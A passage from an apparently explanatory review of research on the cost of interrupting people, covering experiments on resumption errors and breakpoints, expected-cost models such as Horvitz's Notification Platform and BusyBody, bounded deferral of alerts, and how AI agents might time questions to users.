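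A full-screen message that appears without warning hides the cues that remind a person what they were doing, and leaves no time to form new ones. A small signal a few seconds earlier would give them that time, as long as it didn't require an immediate answer. When the message appears, the software should leave everything else as it was, including the cursor, as Lumiere's help window did. An agent that edits a document while its user is answering a question may delete a sentence the user needed as a cue.

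### Mistakes after a few seconds

Very short interruptions can make people lose their place without slowing them much. In two experiments, 300 people repeated a seven-step procedure that they had to follow in order, making a different simple judgement at each step. About every six steps, they had to type a few characters before continuing. The screen gave them little help finding their place again.

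| Average interruption | Wrong step chosen just afterwards | Wrong step chosen at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Errors increased only on the first step after an interruption. Once people had chosen a step, they carried it out as accurately as usual, so the interruptions had disturbed their memory of their place in the task but not their general concentration. People were no slower than usual after the 2.8-second interruptions, so a designer who measured only response times would have missed the errors.

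Fading memory can't fully explain these mistakes, because a 2.8-second interruption lasted about as long as one ordinary step. Interference between memories of recent steps is a more likely cause. Typing letters during the interruption, which also appeared in the main task, had the same effect as typing digits, so an interruption's similarity to the main task doesn't always matter.

Practice may not protect people either. In a later study reported by PsyPost, Altmann and Zach Hambrick had 224 people work through a procedure on two separate days, with random interruptions. Altmann says that a nurse who gives medication more quickly than a less practised colleague will, other things being equal, remember the last completed step less accurately. He adds that experts have probably found ways of keeping their place, so the risk comes with speed and doesn't mean that novices are safer.

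Longer interruptions seem to cause more of these mistakes. In Monk and colleagues' second experiment, students departed from their usual order of clicks about 2% of the time after 3-second interruptions and 10% after 38- or 58-second ones. A wrong click in that task took a moment to correct, but Monk and colleagues cite accident investigations that partly blame interrupted preflight checklists for several plane crashes.

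### The moment of interruption

An interruption between two steps should do less harm than one in the middle of a step, because the person has fewer goals and intermediate results to keep in mind. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) tested this with 50 people who did tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding numbers, answering questions about a passage and filling in forms. Everyone also did the same 20-second side tasks, which were choosing a headline for a news story or deciding whether to trade a share. The side tasks appeared during the main tasks for half the people and between them for the other half.

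Both groups did the same work, so any difference came from timing. The group whose main tasks were interrupted:

- took 3 to 27% longer over them, depending on the task
- made twice as many errors
- rated their annoyance 31 to 106% higher
- had twice the increase in anxiety.

On a 30-second task, the added time is roughly 1 to 8 seconds. Bailey and Konstan conclude that delaying a message by a few seconds can prevent much of the disruption. This benefit depends on the person reaching a breakpoint soon, which was certain when every task lasted half a minute. Someone drafting a contract may not reach one for twenty minutes, and by then the message may be useless.

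Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, looked for breakpoints within longer tasks. They showed 25 people recordings of someone editing a document, summarising a video and searching the web, and asked them to note where one step ended and another began. They treated the points most people agreed on as the best moments to interrupt. They then had 16 students do similar tasks while an experimenter watched their screens and sent a full-screen news story at one of these moments, at a predicted bad moment or at random.

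Students rated their annoyance 56% lower when interrupted at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% lower than at random ones. They also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort, and found the interrupting software more respectful of their work. The comparison with random moments is more useful because a system that ignores timing interrupts more or less at random. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, chose moments by measuring mental workload instead. Interruptions when workload was low caused less annoyance and a shorter resumption lag.

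The least annoying moment to interrupt someone can still be risky, because people are more likely to forget a last tidying-up step, such as taking the original out of a photocopier, if an interruption comes just before it. In Adamczyk and Bailey's study, two of the three best moments to interrupt came after students had finished the main work but before they saved the file. A system that waits for a breakpoint would do better to wait until the file is saved. It also has to recognise the breakpoint, which the experimenter did by eye in the study.

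### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions can also speed people up. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had people answer emails in a simulated office job and interrupted some of them with questions. The interrupted people finished sooner, not counting the time they spent on the interruptions, and their work was of similar quality. But they reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. The researchers suggest that people expect to lose time and work faster to make up for it.

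Monk and colleagues' data show something similar. Students clicked every 0.51 seconds on average between interruptions, and every 0.95 seconds when they weren't interrupted at all. Part of this gap may come from the method, because interruptions were more likely to cut off long pauses than short ones. But the gap is large, and the students knew they would soon lose the screen again.

These results don't contradict Bailey and Konstan, who compared two ways of timing the same interruptions and had no uninterrupted group. But they show that time is a poor measure of harm, since a company that compared only how fast its employees worked could conclude that interruptions were good for them. An hour in a laboratory also doesn't show how long people can keep up the faster pace.

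### The 23-minute figure

Productivity writers often say that a person needs about 23 minutes to recover their concentration after an interruption. The number comes from Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, who gave it as 23 minutes and 15 seconds in a 2006 interview with Gallup. They often credit it to her 2008 experiment with Gudith and Klocke, which didn't measure it.

Mark and her colleagues followed office workers through their days and timed what they did. People resumed most interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and usually worked on about two other things in between. A related paper, *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, González and Harris, 2005), gives an average of about 25 minutes.

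The figure therefore measures how long a person was away from a task, including time spent on other useful work, and doesn't measure concentration. If someone takes a ten-minute call, spends thirteen minutes on an urgent invoice and then returns to a report, the absence is counted as 23 minutes in the average, even if they pick up where they left off immediately.

Counting an interruption as 23 minutes of lost time would badly distort a system's decisions about when to ask. If a person's time is worth $60 an hour, 23 minutes costs $23, and an agent would almost never ask about a $20 difference in fares. If the question takes only half a minute, asking it costs 50 cents.

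Field research shows that people may not go straight back to a task after an interruption, an effect that laboratory experiments miss. A message can lead to a second task and then a third, and the original task may wait until the next day. But a designer can't attribute all of that delay to the message, because office workers often change tasks anyway. Monk and colleagues cite observations that these workers switch about every three minutes.

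Programmers seem to take longer than Monk's students to resume work. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. After stopping in the middle of editing a piece of code, the programmers resumed editing within a minute only about 10% of the time. They often looked through other parts of the code first to remind themselves what they had been doing. Some of that reading would have been necessary without an interruption, so the delay is an upper limit on the time needed to recover from one.

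### When the interruption comes from an agent

In the laboratory experiments, people could complete the interrupting task using only what was in front of them. An agent's question is often harder to answer. A traveller might have asked the agent for a flight half an hour ago and then gone back to a report. To answer a question about the flight, they have to put the report aside and remember what they wanted from the trip. They may lose time both in recalling the request and in returning to the report.

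Memory for goals suggests how to make such a question less disruptive. The agent can give the traveller cues to their earlier goal by repeating the original request, stating what it has done since, and showing the two flights it is choosing between. Without these cues, the traveller may have to read back through the agent's log, which takes longer and lets the report fade further from memory.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* suggests that an interruption disrupts someone less when they are already watching the agent and waiting for it. People who run several agents may be disrupted more, because requests that look alike are poor cues. Three messages that all begin "Which file should I change?" could each bring the wrong project to mind. These are predictions from the theory, and experiments with sums and shopping lists can't show how large the effects are.

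### Putting numbers on the cost

Time is the easiest part of an interruption's cost to price, because software can record how long people take to answer a message and how soon they return to their work. At $60 an hour, the 19 seconds that students in *Assistance or Disruption?* spent on each exchange cost 32 cents. The extra 0.6 seconds of resumption lag in Monk and colleagues' first experiment adds 1 cent, and interrupting someone in the middle of a task, as Bailey and Konstan did, adds at most about 13 cents.

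Interruptions also cause mistakes, which can cost several times as much as the lost time. The brief typing interruptions caused 2 to 4 additional wrong steps per 100 interruptions. If each wrong step costs $50 to fix, that is $1 to $2 per interruption. But this applies to people following a fixed procedure with few reminders. Someone reading the news has no next step to skip, and a checklist that ticks off each completed step should remove most of the risk. A designer therefore has to estimate both the error rate and the cost of an error for the particular work.

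The time people need to get back into complicated work is less certain. In the experiments, people took one or two seconds to make the next click in a familiar sequence, while the programmers often took more than a minute to start editing again. The delay for someone who is interrupted while writing or programming probably lies between these figures, and it depends on how much they were holding in mind.

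Stress and annoyance are the hardest effects to value in seconds or dollars. In experiments, interruptions consistently increase both, and better timing reduces annoyance, but there is no obvious way to convert a 56% lower annoyance rating into time or money. The sessions were also short, usually an hour or less, so they can't show whether people get used to the interruptions or find them harder to bear after a month. Leaving stress out of the calculation for lack of a number has the same effect as setting it to zero. It is safer to choose a rough figure and check whether doubling it would change the system's decisions.

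## Estimating the cost of interrupting someone now

Experiments measure how disruptive interruptions are on average, but the same message disrupts a person more at some moments than at others. A chime that is harmless while a traveller waits for coffee can spoil a client presentation ten minutes later. A system can't observe how hard someone is concentrating, so it has to estimate this from evidence such as typing, voices in the room or a calendar entry.

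### The expected cost of interruption

Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe the Notification Platform, a Microsoft Research system that decided whether and how to pass on messages. It sorted a person's situation into about 15 attentional states, including intense work alone, conversation in the office, driving and sleeping. The expected cost of interruption (ECI) is the cost of interrupting in each state, weighted by the probability of that state:

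ECI(D) = Σ p(S | E) × C(D, S)

D is the kind of interruption, S is a state, E is the evidence, and Σ means adding up over all the states.

Suppose an agent wants to ask a traveller a question and considers three states:

| State | Probability | Cost of a message with a chime | Cost of a small silent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting | 20% | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Working alone | 30% | $2.00 | $0.50 |
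| Free | 50% | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The chime's expected cost is 0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $2 + 0.5 × $0.20 = $2.70, and the silent message's is $0.80. If an answer is worth $1.50, the agent should send the question silently. An agent that considered only the most likely state would estimate that the chime costs $0.20 and use it. Most of the chime's expected cost comes from the 20% chance that the traveller is presenting. If a microphone picks up no voices and the probabilities change to 2%, 38% and 60%, the chime's expected cost falls to $1.08.

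The costs come from asking people what they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state, leaving aside the value of the message. Horvitz and Apacible (2003) report in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* that people were comfortable answering in dollars. People's answers put a price on stress and annoyance, which laboratory measurements don't, but they may be bad guesses. In the Notification Platform, users could start from default costs and adjust them with sliders.

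### The Interruption Workbench

Researchers built the first version of the platform's probability model by hand. Horvitz and Apacible then developed the Interruption Workbench, which learned a model for one person from recordings of that person at work.

The software logged which program was in use, typing and mouse activity, switches between programs, and signs of a finished task, such as a sent message or closed file. It also checked the calendar for any meeting under way, including its location and end time. A microphone detected conversation, and a camera with head-tracking software detected whether the person was at the desk and facing the screen. A separate camera filmed over the person's shoulder.

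Participants later watched this video and marked the points where the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high. They could also give each level a dollar value for being interrupted by a phone call, a visual alert, or an alert with sound. The software cut the recording into two-second periods, each with a label and the events logged during it. It used 85% of the periods, chosen at random, to build a Bayesian network, and the rest to test it.

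Horvitz and Apacible report results for two people, with about five hours of recordings each. The table shows how often the model identified the right level.

| Evidence | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common level) | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar only | 53% | 44% |
| Sound and camera | 55% | 54% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
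| Everything | 73% | 64% |

Computer activity alone gave more than half of the improvement over guessing for Person 1 and most of it for Person 2. For Person 2, adding the calendar, microphone and camera raised accuracy by only four points.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on a new day. Person 1's level changed 202 times in 9,384 periods, or about once every minute and a half. Because the split was random, most test periods came from stretches of unchanged level that also contained training periods, often from two seconds earlier. Testing on a separate day would have avoided this.

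The models also transferred badly between people. Person 1's model was right 28% of the time for Person 2, and Person 2's was right 32% of the time for Person 1. Both did worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on data from both people and a third person was right 55% and 66% of the time, but because it was tested on people in its training data, these results don't show how accurate it would be for someone new.

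Accuracy figures also don't measure calibration, and the ECI formula depends on calibrated probabilities. In the traveller example, a model that assigned a 5% chance to a presentation when the true chance was 20% would underestimate the expected cost by about $1.50.

### Sensors in offices

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), studied which sensors would be worth building before they built any. They recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, the administrators responded to a computer prompt by rating how interruptible they were from 1 to 5. Researchers then went through the recordings and noted events that sensors could have detected, such as talking, phone calls and typing.

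A model using these simulated sensors separated the least interruptible moments from the rest with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing that a moment was not among the least interruptible would have been right 68% of the time. Forty people who watched clips of the recordings got 76.9% right, but they did not know the administrators, while the model had learned from the administrators' own ratings. A close colleague might have done better than both the model and the viewers.

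Some of the model's success may come from the labelling. On 54 occasions the administrators heard the prompt but didn't answer, nearly always because they were on the phone or had a visitor. The researchers reasonably counted these occasions as least interruptible, but the unanswered prompts make up a quarter of that group and make talking look more predictive.

*Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, 2004) tested real sensors with ten employees of a corporate research laboratory. The model was 79.5% accurate at detecting whether a person was at the least interruptible level, compared with 70.1% for always guessing that they were not. It identified only 135 of the 292 moments at that level, so a system relying on it would still have interrupted at more than half of them. About three-quarters of the moments it flagged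 were actually at that level.

Models for each type of job did better:

| Group | Always guessing | All sensors | Computer activity and laptop microphone | All sensors except microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 managers | 70.3% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 81.6% |
| 5 researchers | 68.0% | 81.1% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| 3 interns | 73.6% | 80.1% | – | 80.1% |

The laptop figure for researchers covers four of the five. The models differed because the same behaviour meant different things. Managers were more interruptible when using the mouse, since that usually meant they weren't talking to anyone, while researchers were less interruptible when using it in a programming tool. This helps explain why a model trained on one person can fail for another.

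Other people's data can still improve a new user's model when it has little data from that user. Fogarty and colleagues added the managers' answers to a model for researchers, giving them a fifth of the normal weight. This improved the model's predictions while it had few answers from researchers, but the advantage disappeared as more came in.

### The cost of asking for labels

A personal model needs labels from the person, and each request for a label interrupts them. One intern in the laboratory study found the prompts so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the sensors early.

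*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the Workbench's video sessions with a small window that appeared during work, with the sound of a harp and two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users chose how many times an hour it could appear, and it went away if they ignored it for a minute. The software combined their answers with computer activity, calendar entries, location and detected speech. One participant set the cost of interruption at $1 when busy and nothing when free, so that participant's expected cost in dollars was equal to the probability of being busy.

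After several weeks, the models for four employees were right 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of the time. Horvitz and colleagues give no base rates, so these numbers are hard to interpret. If the first employee was busy 85% of the time, 87% would be only slightly better than always guessing "busy". The participants found the prompts somewhat annoying.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, tested whether BusyBody could learn from fewer prompts. They randomly assigned employees to four versions and analysed data from 37 employees after two weeks. The first version prompted at random times. The second prompted when the model was unsure, with the probability of "busy" between 25% and 75%. The third compared the value of a better model with the cost of the prompt. The fourth did the same and also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the person's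 situation, then restored them when they became relevant again.

| When the system asked | Prompts per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When unsure | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The version with forgetting asked almost nothing in the second week and was about as accurate as the best of the others. (Everyone also received two random test prompts an hour, which the daily counts leave out and the annoyance scores include.)

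The models may not have been useful. People answered "busy" to 73% of the random prompts. If the other groups were about as busy, always guessing "busy" would have been more accurate than any of the four models. The experiment gives good evidence that a system can ask less often, but weak evidence that its predictions were useful enough to justify the prompts.

LookOut avoided prompting people by using what they did next as a label. That works for predicting whether someone will open a calendar, but people seldom do anything that directly reveals how much an interruption would cost them.

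### Measuring disruption instead of asking

People's answers also depend on how the question defines "busy". The original BusyBody users were told to choose "busy" if they would rather hold back messages that might be important. Kapoor and Horvitz told people to choose it only if they wouldn't stop to read a message they knew was urgent. Someone writing a routine report might answer "busy" to the first question and "not busy" to the second.

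*Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005) measured behaviour instead. Twenty programmers spent 70 minutes fixing and extending a drawing program. About every three minutes an icon flashed, and they could choose when to click it and do a mental multiplication problem. They usually finished an edit before clicking. Their 475 response times fell into three groups, averaging about 2, 7 and 43 seconds.

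A model that used only activity in the code editor predicted whether a programmer would respond immediately or after a delay with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for always guessing "immediate". Recent edits were the best single predictor. Only 43% of responses were immediate when the programmer had changed the text more than once in the previous 15 seconds.

In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) predicted the resumption lag. They broke tasks such as video editing into steps and interrupted 12 people between steps. The best predictors were how large a unit of work had just ended, how much the person had to remember from one step to the next, and how hard the next step was. A model using these three features classified the lags as short, medium or long with 63% accuracy.

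On new tasks with 12 other people, accuracy fell to 53%. Iqbal and Bailey compare this with 33% for guessing at random among three groups, but always choosing the largest group would have been right 47% of the time, so the method gained only six points. Even so, the average lags rose in the predicted order, from about 0.5 seconds to 1.0 and 1.7. The method requires someone to describe the steps of each task in advance, which is practical for a checklist but difficult for writing a report.

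None of these measures captures the whole cost. A person may click on a message at once and then lose their place in the report they were writing. They may also leave a message unopened for an hour because they are out at lunch, in which case the delay is long but the message disrupted nothing.

### Detecting breakpoints

Instead of estimating a cost in dollars, a system can also look for breakpoints, moments in a task when experiments found interruptions less harmful. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) recorded six people doing their own writing, image editing or programming. Twenty-four observers watched the videos and marked large, medium and small breakpoints. For someone writing a document, a large breakpoint might be switching to email, a medium one moving to another section, and a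 small one starting the next paragraph. Iqbal and Bailey kept the breakpoints that enough observers agreed on and trained models to recognise them from actions such as saving a file or changing programs.

The model for large breakpoints was 87.1% accurate, against a base rate of 50%. Models that separated medium breakpoints, small ones and ordinary moments were 69 to 76% accurate, against base rates of 39 to 51%. Results varied much more when the six people marked breakpoints in their own recordings. The model for large breakpoints detected between 40% and 100% of them, and the model for smaller breakpoints detected only 14% of those marked by one programmer.

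The 50% base rate comes from a test set with roughly equal numbers of large breakpoints and other moments. In the full recordings, only about 3% of the ten-second periods contained a large breakpoint that the observers agreed on. The model detected 90% of these but also flagged 16% of other moments. At those rates, 1,000 periods would produce about 27 correct detections and 150 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would be correct. Some of the false alarms would fall at smaller breakpoints, where an interruption still does less harm than usual.

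Iqbal and Bailey later tested their models on unfamiliar tasks (*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, 2007). The models still detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the types apart.

Phones and wearable sensors can also detect signs of a break. Ho and Intille used motion sensors on the body to detect changes such as standing up, and found that messages at those moments were less disruptive. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* examines whether the end of a period of phone use is a good moment to interrupt, since the person's attention is already shifting. Early phones were too slow to run a full probability model, so in *Bayesphone*, Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005) had another computer work out the best actions in advance and stored them on the phone.

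### Language models that read the screen

Recent systems give a language model the user's screen instead of a list of chosen signals. *ProAgentBench* (2026) tests models on screenshots and a profile of the user's occupation, expertise and preferences. The model first decides whether the person needs help now, and writes an offer only if so. *Deep Personalization* (2026) has a model infer the person's immediate goal from a series of screenshots. The prompt includes an instruction to offer support only when the benefit of interrupting "clearly outweighs the cost".

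A language model can use evidence that older systems couldn't interpret, such as a half-written message saying "joining the call now". But if the model only answers yes or no to whether it should interrupt, that answer combines the value of the help with the cost of the interruption. For example, someone may badly need help with a spreadsheet while explaining it to their manager. If the system interrupts then, the designer can't tell whether it overestimated the need or failed to notice the conversation.

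A designer could instead ask the model for the probabilities that the person is presenting, working alone, or free, and put them into the ECI formula with costs the person has chosen. The designer would still have to check the probabilities against what people were doing.

### Privacy

The best evidence of whether someone is busy can also reveal what they are saying and writing. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues let the administrators they recorded press the space bar to stop recording for half an hour, or have past recordings destroyed. The researchers also put up signs for visitors and showed clips only to observers who didn't recognise the person.

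The later laboratory study stored only the times when sound started and stopped. Door and motion sensors can't record a conversation. Removing the microphone lowered accuracy by six points for the managers' model and two for the researchers' model, and made no difference for the interns. A designer can therefore sometimes give up the most intrusive sensor with little loss of accuracy, but has to check this for each kind of work.

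What screenshots capture is harder to limit, because they may include medical details, passwords and messages from people who never agreed to be observed. BusyBody could run entirely on the user's computer, and a screen-reading agent that does the same avoids sending images elsewhere. The estimates are sensitive too, since an employer could use a record of when someone was "free" to judge how hard they work.

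### When the agent sees only a chat or terminal

Many agents have no access to a camera, microphone or calendar. In a chat window, an agent may have a record of when the person last wrote, how quickly they answered earlier messages, and what they have said about their plans. In a terminal, it may also be able to check whether the window is active and when project files last changed. File changes are a rough substitute for the editing activity that helped predict programmers' response times.

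Even one such clue can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a traveller is busy 60% of the time, and an interruption costs $2 when they are busy and $0.20 when they are free. The expected cost is 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $0.20 = $1.28. Then the traveller sends the agent a message. If they do this in 10% of busy minutes and 60% of free ones, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that they are busy:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.2

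The expected cost falls to 0.2 × $2 + 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.56, so a question worth a dollar is now worth sending.

Silence is much less informative, because the person may be away, reading the agent's last answer or working hard in another window. An agent can learn from reply times without sending extra prompts, but only about the moments when it chose to write. If it never writes in the morning, it won't learn whether the person is usually free then.

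Better evidence about how busy someone is helps only if it could change the decision to interrupt. A question that could save a $400 ticket is worth sending whether the interruption costs 20 cents or $2, so the agent doesn't need to read the traveller's screen first. For a question worth about a dollar, knowing whether the traveller is busy would determine whether to send it, but would prevent a loss of at most a dollar or so. That is a small benefit in return for continuous access to someone's screen, though it adds up if the agent has many such questions.

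## Choosing when to deliver an alert

An alert doesn't need an answer, so a system can hold it back, combine it with others or leave it for the person to find. Each of these takes less of the person's attention, but they get the news later. To choose a moment, a system has to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be now and compare that with the harm of waiting.

### What an alert is worth

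Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out this comparison for email. They measure urgency by expected criticality, which is how much a person can expect to lose for each minute that a message goes unread. The system sorts messages into classes with different rates of loss and weights each rate by its probability:

Expected criticality = Σ p(class | evidence) × loss per minute in that class

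Suppose an airline emails a traveller. There is a 20% chance that the message is urgent and each minute of delay in reading it costs the traveller $1, and an 80% chance that it is routine and each minute costs 5 cents. Its expected criticality is 0.2 × $1 + 0.8 × $0.05 = $0.24 a minute.

People also check their email without being told to, so an alert saves only the time until the next check:

- Value of alerting = expected criticality × expected minutes until the person would look anyway
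- Net value = value of alerting − expected cost of interrupting

The system should send the alert if the net value is above zero. For a traveller whose expected cost is $2.70 for a chime and $0.80 for a silent message, the results are:

| Traveller would look anyway in | Value of alerting | Net value with a chime | Net value if silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $4.80 | $2.10 | $4.00 |
| 5 minutes | $1.20 | −$1.50 | $0.40 |
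| 2 minutes | $0.48 | −$2.22 | −$0.32 |

The silent message has the highest net value in every row because the formula gives each form of alert the same benefit, as if people always noticed it. If the traveller notices a silent message only half the time, its net value in the top row falls to $2.40 − $0.80 = $1.60, and the chime becomes the better choice. A designer should multiply the benefit of each form by the chance that the person notices it.

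The same arithmetic can justify combining messages. If three messages are worth $1.20 each, none justifies a $2.70 chime on its own. Suppose one chime for all three costs $3.00, because the longer summary takes more attention. The messages are worth $3.60 in total, so the net value is $0.60. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values overstates the benefit when the messages are about the same thing.

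Assuming that each minute of delay does the same harm is also a simplification. News about a three o'clock meeting gets more urgent as three o'clock approaches, but after that, further delay does little extra harm because the person has few options left.

### How Priorities judged email

Horvitz and colleagues built a family of prototypes called Priorities, which estimated expected criticality from the text and header of each email. They used the same kind of classifier as LookOut, with an added step that turned its scores into probabilities. Besides single words, the classifier could use clues that the researchers had chosen by hand:

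- whether the sender was a person or a mailing list, where the sender stood in the company, and whether the user had replied to them before
- whether the message went only to the user
- phrases such as "as soon as possible" and "can you"
- future dates, which suggest that something is still to come, and past-tense phrases such as "took care of", which suggest that it is over
- length, attachments and signs of junk mail.

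The researchers trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, split roughly equally between high and low priority. To check the results, one of them used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate 200 messages that had arrived over three days. The ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates.

This is a good result for sorting an inbox, but it comes from one person who had helped to design the system. The correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were ten times too high, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the system would send far too many alerts.

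Priorities could play a different sound for each level of urgency, open an important message in the middle of the screen, or forward it to a mobile phone or pager when the user had been away from the office for some time. Many Microsoft employees tried a version that worked this way. A more advanced version, Priorities-Attend, also estimated the user's attention and used the net-value rule to decide on alerts. Horvitz and colleagues do not report testing whether its users were better off.

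### Bounded deferral

The net-value rule compares alerting now with leaving the person to find the message. A system can also wait for a better moment. Under bounded deferral, it holds the alert until the person is free or a set time has passed.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show how to choose this limit. They assume that an alert costs c if the person is busy and nothing if the person is free. Let f(t) be the loss from a delay of t minutes, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy after t minutes. If the system sets its limit at t, the total expected cost is:

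W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

The left-hand part covers a person who is still busy at the limit and so bears both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a person who becomes free at some earlier time s and loses only f(s). Differentiating gives:

W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t) = g(t) × [f′(t) − c × h(t)]

The chance per minute that a person who is still busy becomes free is h(t) = −g′(t) ÷ g(t). The system should keep waiting as long as c × h(t), the interruption cost multiplied by this chance, is larger than f′(t), the delay cost per minute, because the expected cost is still falling.

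If an interruption costs 60 units and delay costs 5 units a minute, the system should wait while the chance is above 5 ÷ 60, or 1 in 12. Suppose the chance falls the longer the person stays busy:

| Minute of waiting | Chance of becoming free | Expected saving | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 15% | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 10% | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6% | 3.6 | 5 |

The system should deliver the alert as soon as the person is free, or after four minutes if they are still busy. About 73% of alerts would reach a free person before the four-minute limit. If the penalty for delay were 10 units a minute, the limit would be two minutes.

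If the chance that the person will soon be free and the loss from each minute of delay both stay constant, the better choice between alerting and waiting is the same every minute. The system should then either alert at once or wait until the person is free, with no time limit. A limit makes sense when the person is becoming less likely to be free soon, or when a deadline is approaching. A traveller loses little by hearing about a gate change ten minutes late, unless boarding is about to close. The limit should fall just before the loss starts to rise steeply.

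Checking one minute at a time can also make the system interrupt when waiting would cost less. Someone in a meeting that ends in eight minutes has almost no chance of becoming free in the next minute, so the rule would interrupt at once, at a cost of 60. Waiting until the meeting ends would cost 8 × 5 = 40. If the meeting had 20 minutes left, waiting would cost 100 and the system should interrupt. Achloptas and Horvitz avoid the error by comparing the total cost of each promising limit with the cost of alerting immediately and the cost of waiting until the person is free.

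An alert usually has some interruption cost even when the person is free. In that case, the designer should set c to the cost when the person is busy minus the cost when they are free.

### How soon busy people become free

Bounded deferral works best when busy periods are short. Achloptas and Horvitz re-examined the recordings of the two Interruption Workbench users. Periods of high interruption cost averaged 21 seconds for one, a program manager, and 202 seconds for the other, a software developer.

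They then studied 113 Microsoft employees who used an experimental telephone system. The employees had written rules for when they were busy, based on which program was active and whether a microphone detected conversation. Between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on three working days, the system recorded 4,803 busy periods, averaging 43 seconds each. Most ended within one or two minutes.

For the two people in the recordings, Achloptas and Horvitz estimate that an alert would wait an average of 11 and 101 seconds, half of each person's average busy period. These estimates are right only if the busy periods are all about equally long. When lengths vary, the average wait is longer, because long periods take up more of the day and an alert is more likely to arrive during one. In the larger study, the lengths had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, which implies an average wait of about 53 seconds, longer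 than the average busy period.

At 5 units a minute, waiting 53 seconds loses between 4 and 5 units but avoids an interruption cost of 60. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the person were actually busy in half of the moments that seemed free.

The 4,803 busy periods add up to only about ten minutes per employee per day. People surely concentrated for longer than that, so the detector's rules must have missed much of their work. The rules may also have treated people as free when they briefly left a document to look something up. The study shows that a simple detector rarely delays an alert for long, but it doesn't show that the alert then arrives at a good moment.

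### Immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled delivery

In bounded deferral, software decides when to deliver an alert. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, compared this approach, called mediated delivery, with three others. Immediate delivery interrupts as soon as there is something to deliver. Negotiated delivery announces the item, as a badge on an icon does, and lets the person decide when to open it. Scheduled delivery presents items at fixed times.

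Thirty-six people tried all four methods while playing a video game in which they steered stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching problems interrupted the game. Each problem hid the game, which kept running.

| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
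| Switching between tasks less often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Solving the problems correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Solving all the problems | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Solving them promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

McFarlane gives one player's scores as an example. The player saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with negotiated delivery, 46 with either immediate or mediated delivery, and 39 with scheduled delivery.

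Negotiated delivery did so well at the game partly because people put off the other work. In *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1999), an earlier report on the same experiment, McFarlane notes that players were procrastinating rather than using the extra time to choose more carefully. A badge therefore suits a newsletter but not a gate change ten minutes before boarding.

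Scheduled delivery probably did worse in this experiment than it would in an office. Problems arrived every 25 seconds in batches of about seven, and players had to clear them all while diplomats kept falling. In an office, a half-written report doesn't change while its author reads seven messages. Mediated delivery was also at a disadvantage, because its software estimated how busy a player was only by counting the diplomats on the screen. Its middling results may be due more to that rule than to mediation.

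Seventeen people liked negotiated delivery best, seven chose mediated, six immediate and five scheduled, and one gave no valid ranking. People tended to play best with the method they preferred, but their ratings of their own skills before the experiment didn't predict how well they did. This suggests letting people try several methods before they choose one, though they may have preferred a method partly because they did well with it.

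### Waiting for a breakpoint

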